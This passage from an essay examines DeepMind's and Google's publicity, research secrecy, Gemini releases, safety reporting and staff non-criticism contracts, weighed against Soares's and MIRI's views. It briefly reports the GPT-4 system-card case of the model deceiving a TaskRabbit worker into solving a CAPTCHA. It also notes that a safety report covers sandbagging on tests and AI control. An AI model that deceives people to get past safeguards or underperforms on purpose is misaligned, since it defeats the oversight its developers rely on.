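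Other assumptions of the model fail too. In the model, the teams' information is accurate, but hype exaggerates and the rumour about Anthropic was false. All the teams know the same amount, so the model doesn't cover one quiet laboratory among several loud ones. Chance determines each team's capability, whereas real companies can become more capable by using publicity to raise money and hire people. The teams also race once for a single prize, while Google and OpenAI release products every few months and learn from each other.

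Even within the model, secrecy isn't always safer. If two teams hardly mind losing to each other (*e* = 0.2) and precautions affect the outcome more than capability does (µ = 0.5), the risk is 72% when each team knows only its own capability and 35% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust teams would need to agree to slow down together.

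### What silence costs

One commenter on Soares's post said DeepMind's approach made them nervous because they didn't want to be "blindsided by something extremely capable" whose properties a company had decided quietly or hadn't worried about at all. If people outside the company don't know a system exists, the public can't object to it and governments can't prepare for it.

Soares could reply that a laboratory can describe a system soberly, to regulators and the public alike, without promoting it. Nor is he asking companies to use contracts to stop their staff from criticising them. These points answer much of the worry but not all of it, because it is hard to explain why a system is dangerous without revealing that it is impressive. The GPT-4 system card describes a test in which the model, by pretending to have a vision impairment, got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve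 a CAPTCHA for it. That result is a warning to regulators, but it could also attract investors.

In October 2023, the LessWrong user 307th made a broader complaint in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. 307th argued that people worried about AI were so afraid of speeding it up that they avoided useful work, including publishing alignment research. 307th said they were also giving up jobs at leading laboratories, where they could have worked with the best models and influenced the people building them, for what 307th considered a minor slowdown. 307th listed Soares's post about DeepMind as an example.

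307th also thought the movement would lose its credibility by withdrawing. Governments listen to warnings about AI partly because famous AI researchers make them, and those researchers became famous by advancing capabilities. This applies fairly well to Hassabis, since some of his authority when he urges caution comes from the publicity around AlphaGo and AlphaFold.

A commenter replied that people should weigh the pros and cons case by case. If an idea would help build AGI and someone else is bound to publish it eventually, a researcher loses little by waiting until then to discuss it. 307th answered that the commenter was still treating speed as a concern equal to safety, and that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about speed altogether. That goes too far, since more time is useful for safety research. But 307th is right that people tend to be quicker to count the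 harm they might do by publishing than the good.

The complaint is much stronger against secrecy in research than against avoiding hype. Alignment researchers lose nothing when DeepMind doesn't stage another million-dollar match, but they may lose a lot when colleagues stop sharing ideas. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a LessWrong post by someone outside the institute, complains that people avoid discussing in detail how AGI might work, for fear of helping someone build it, and that this "massively hampers the alignment discussion".

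Silence does the most harm when work belongs to both alignment and capabilities research, such as the more interpretable methods that a commenter raised in reply to Soares. A rule against publishing anything that advances capabilities would keep that work unpublished too. 307th expects most promising alignment research to advance capabilities, because working out how to build a safe general intelligence involves learning how to build one.

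### Quiet about capabilities, loud about danger

MIRI has tried both silence and publicity. In 2018 it decided to keep most new research results internal by default. By 2024 it was putting policy and communications ahead of research. Harlan Stewart of its communications team explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and gained some hope that governments might agree to halt frontier AI.

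MIRI's communications strategy for that year aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI rejected advice to sound more moderate, and it asked people who had kept quiet about the danger to start talking to their friends and families. It also planned a short book for general readers, and in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published one, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also wrote a LessWrong post that year, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urging people to say plainly what they believe about the risks.

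This is consistent with his praise for DeepMind. In another post, which 307th quotes, he calls pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asks the people doing it to stop. He judges publicity by what the audience will do in response, so he dislikes hype, which brings more people and money into that work, and wants warnings, which might persuade governments to end it.

Warnings about AI don't always have the effect the speaker hopes for, however. Musk had long warned about its dangers, and he and Altman founded OpenAI as a competitor to Google partly because they feared what Google would do with AI. Altman chose to compete because he didn't believe anyone could stop AI from being built. MIRI therefore has to persuade people that a worldwide halt is possible as well as that AI is dangerous. Someone who accepts only the danger may decide, as Altman did, that the safest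 thing is to build it first.

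## What DeepMind has done since

Nineteen days after Soares thanked DeepMind for avoiding publicity, Alphabet merged it with Google Brain. Hassabis's note to staff on 20 April 2023, which Google DeepMind published, is largely about speed. He described a world in which AI helps solve humanity's biggest problems, and wrote that the merger would help "get to that future faster" and that this called for "greater speed". He added that the laboratory had to build more general AI "safely and responsibly". He also wrote that he and Google's other AI leaders had been coordinating for months, so DeepMind had probably begun to change course before Soares posted.

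LessWrong readers noticed the word "faster". One commenter quoted the sentence and added "Yikes", and another called the merger bad news for anyone hoping to gain time or avoid a race. A third wondered what would happen to DeepMind's safety team. A fourth thought Hassabis sounded like someone who had to go along with a decision he hadn't made.

That last reading has some support. Hassabis and Suleyman once persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google, and lawyers and bankers spent three years on the attempt, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. But wanting independence doesn't mean wanting to go slowly, and Hassabis may have disliked the merger while still badly wanting to win. He made his "wartime" remark to Mallaby about five months after ChatGPT came out, which puts it within weeks of the merger. He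 complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn".

### Promoting and releasing Gemini

The merged laboratory's main project was Gemini, a family of models that work with text, images and sound. Google launched it in December 2023 with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person draw and chat about the drawing live. After journalists asked, Google acknowledged that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. This is a clearer case of hype than anything in Soares's post, because the video made Gemini look more capable than it was. The AlphaGo match was also a spectacle, but AlphaGo really did beat Lee Sedol.

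Within four months Hassabis was complaining about hype himself. *Is AI the new crypto?* (Sloan, 2024) quotes him as telling the Financial Times that AI had attracted hype "and maybe some grifting", which "clouds the science and the research". He wanted a "more scientific approach to building AGI because of its significance". Sloan's article came out exactly a year after Soares's post, and Hassabis and Soares seem to agree.

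But Hassabis worries that hype misleads people about the science, while Soares worries that it draws money and people into capabilities research. A sober, accurate announcement of a powerful model would meet Hassabis's objection. By Soares's standard, it could do more harm than a misleading video, because the investors it attracts won't be disappointed later.

Google kept promoting Gemini heavily. In March 2025 it presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks of AI ability "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026 it unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual developer conference and promised to release it the next month. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and it still hadn't released the model when August began. Google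 advertised this model before it could release it, whereas DeepMind used to keep AlphaGo's and AlphaStar's wins secret until it was ready to publicize them.

That delay shouldn't count as restraint. Google told Nolan that the model was in testing, but three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing AI coding. One of them had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said colleagues were pushing themselves "because it is a race".

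Google then gave paying customers access to two of its most advanced models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, within four weeks. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the daily running of DeepMind in August, wrote the announcements. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the first model on 30 September as "our next era of frontier intelligence". Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, as he announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the second model as Google's strongest, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced its wider release on 10 November.

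Google was more careful with Carbon than with Argon in one way. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that a select group of cybersecurity defenders got Carbon first. Google advertises the model's skill at cybersecurity, which attackers can also use, so it makes sense to let defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems before everyone else has the model. Soares would presumably welcome this kind of later deployment, and Google's motive was probably safety.

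But the head start lasted less than two weeks, while DeepMind never offered Gopher to the public. According to Keverenge, Google also let developers use Carbon at half price until 1 December, which gave them a reason to hurry.

Google does at least sell these models mainly as tools for coding, office work and cyber defence, not as steps towards AGI. That is more restrained than calling Gato a "generalist". It probably wouldn't reassure Soares much, because Google also advertises Carbon's "long horizon capabilities", its ability to carry out long tasks, and investors and rivals can work out what that implies about AGI.

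A better defence of Google is that its publicity matters less than it used to. In 2016 AlphaGo could introduce people to the idea that AGI might be coming. By 2026 the big laboratories were all racing already, and a new slogan was unlikely to attract many more competitors. Google could still make existing competitors hurry, as it did when Gemini 3 prompted OpenAI's "code red", but OpenAI was reacting at least partly to the model's quality.

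### Six months' silence

DeepMind has become more private about its research. In early April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder for them to publish. The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals. The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic", according to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

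The scientists gave commercial reasons for this. Three former employees said the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or show Gemini's weaknesses next to rivals such as GPT-4. DeepMind didn't deny changing its policy. It said it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests, and that it still shared a lot of work with academics. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to the 2023 merger. If that is right, the merger led DeepMind to promote its products more and share less of its research.

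Márquez quotes a current researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. Eight Google researchers published that paper in 2017. It introduced the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models, and it probably helped OpenAI more than all the press coverage of AlphaGo did. The Chinchilla paper, which Soares was sad to see, would also be an obvious candidate for the embargo. On publication, DeepMind has moved a long way in the direction he recommended.

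It has done so using a different test from his. Soares would ask whether a paper brings AGI closer, while DeepMind's managers, on this account, ask whether it hurts Google. Both tests often lead to the same decision about language model research, since a method that improves Gemini would also improve its rivals, but they lead to different decisions about research on these systems' flaws. ITdaily reports that DeepMind stopped some papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors, and others that revealed vulnerabilities in other companies' models, in case they looked hostile. Some of that work could help people judge whether a model is safe to use, and keeping it secret does little to slow a race to AGI.

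The embargo is also fairly short, at six months. DeepMind took a year to publish its work on Gopher, long before anyone reported these rules. Six months may still be enough for a finding to go out of date when companies release new models every few weeks, but a competitor waiting for a paper loses six months at most.

One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that the restrictions drove some people out of DeepMind. In one week in June 2026, according to Nolan, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Employees attributed the year's departures to money and to frustration at being behind, so the publishing rules may have had little to do with these two. But people who change employers take a lot of what they know with them, so if the rules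 make scientists unhappy enough to leave, they could spread some of the knowledge they were meant to protect.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, made the opposite complaint to Soares's. She told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Holding back such a tool would be a loss, and Soares's argument doesn't require it, since predicting protein shapes does little to bring on AGI. But she may be worrying too much if the embargo covers only generative AI.

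### Safety reports

Soares wanted laboratories to be quieter about what their systems can do and more open about the dangers. In early 2025 Google did the reverse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it released the model on 25 March, it boasted about benchmarks but did not publish a model card, which explains how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page card appeared three weeks later. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". A longer report followed in late June.

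At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about its safety testing and to disclose how outsiders such as governments took part in it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers called the release "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter to Hassabis, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). Google had already called the charge that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply to the letter, in which the company said that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

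Google probably tested Gemini 2.5 Pro properly, in which case its fault was secrecy, not recklessness. But when journalists asked earlier whether government agencies took part in the testing, Google refused to confirm it, though the public was already using the model. Google had also called the early version a "preview" and promised a fuller report once the model was final. To prevent that delay, the lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it.

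Other companies were also cutting back on safety reporting. Nolan notes that Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as thin, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't one of the most advanced models. This looks like the decline in standards that OpenAI staff had worried about before GPT-4, though companies could also skip such reports for reasons other than a race. DeepMind had done better with Gopher, when it published a study of the risks straight away, although outsiders couldn't use the model.

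Google handled Gemini 4 Argon much better. On the day Google opened the model to everyone, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's safety work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, covers whether people could misuse the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also covers independent testing and whether the model might notice it is being tested and do badly on purpose.

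Other sections cover how Google watches for misuse after launch and acts against accounts. They also cover AI control, the practice of limiting the harm a system could do even if its aims were bad. All of this came out in the month of the model's release, whereas the longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro took about three months.

A report like this can help outsiders judge whether a model is safe, and rivals probably learn little from it about how to build a more powerful one. Soares could applaud such reports and still wish that Google hadn't built Argon.

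### The staff contracts

Some DeepMind employees were less free to discuss risk than the company's safety posts suggest. On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff in Britain had contracts forbidding them to criticise Google for life. The newspaper read one contract and interviewed two current employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that the two spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. It isn't clear how many employees have such contracts.

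The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military work and then criticised the company in public despite the clause. Liguori had always been ready to lose her job but found the prospect of Google suing her "different", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion and some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*.

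Google said it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has removed it from new contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson's statement to the Washington Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, but Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss Google's contract with the Israeli government, and that the company deleted links she posted internally if they contained the word "genocide".

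The employees also want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, and they have a good case. If Google never means to use the clause, it loses almost nothing by deleting it. If the clause stays, a researcher who wants to warn the public has to trust future executives to keep a promise made by current ones. British law protects some whistleblowers, but not everyone who criticises an employer, and most people won't want to go to court to find out whether they're protected. One employee told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

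Liguori's objections were about war and surveillance, but the clause would also cover objections about AGI getting out of control. It restricts the kind of speech that Soares and MIRI want more of, while leaving Google free to promote Gemini as much as it likes.

### What Hassabis would do, and whether it matters

In 2022 Hassabis said that DeepMind might "potentially" have a responsibility to pause as AI approached a grey zone. His 2024 wish for a more scientific approach to AGI fits with that, but a blog post he co-wrote in February 2025 fits less well. The post defended Google's recent decision to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

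The reasoning for giving up a rule about weapons also applies well to refusing a pause, though the two decisions are different. Competition is likely to be fiercest when AGI is close, which is when Hassabis had thought a pause might be needed. Mallaby told Axios that "the classic criticism" of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though Mallaby added that successful founders are often like this. He also describes Hassabis as willing to accept rules only if they bind everyone. Together, these accounts suggest that Hassabis might join a general pause but would be unlikely to begin one alone.

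In any case, the decision has not been Hassabis's to make since August 2026. He told staff he was giving up day-to-day responsibilities to have "time and space to focus on the big picture". Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president who reports directly to Pichai, and Google did not appoint a new DeepMind chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced DeepMind's independence. Google disputed that, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis had an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

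Even if Google's account is right, Hassabis's opinions are now a poor guide to what the laboratory will do, and we can infer little about him from the rush of Gemini 4 releases. His opinions may have been an imperfect guide for some time. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him before the change, and another had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that he is frequently in the London office and regularly visits California. The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the publication rules date from his time as chief executive, so he bears some responsibility for those.

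Kavukcuoglu now deserves more attention from anyone trying to predict DeepMind's conduct. In 2021 he explained that selling Gopher wasn't DeepMind's focus. Five years later he announced that Carbon was available to developers and businesses, less than two weeks after introducing it.
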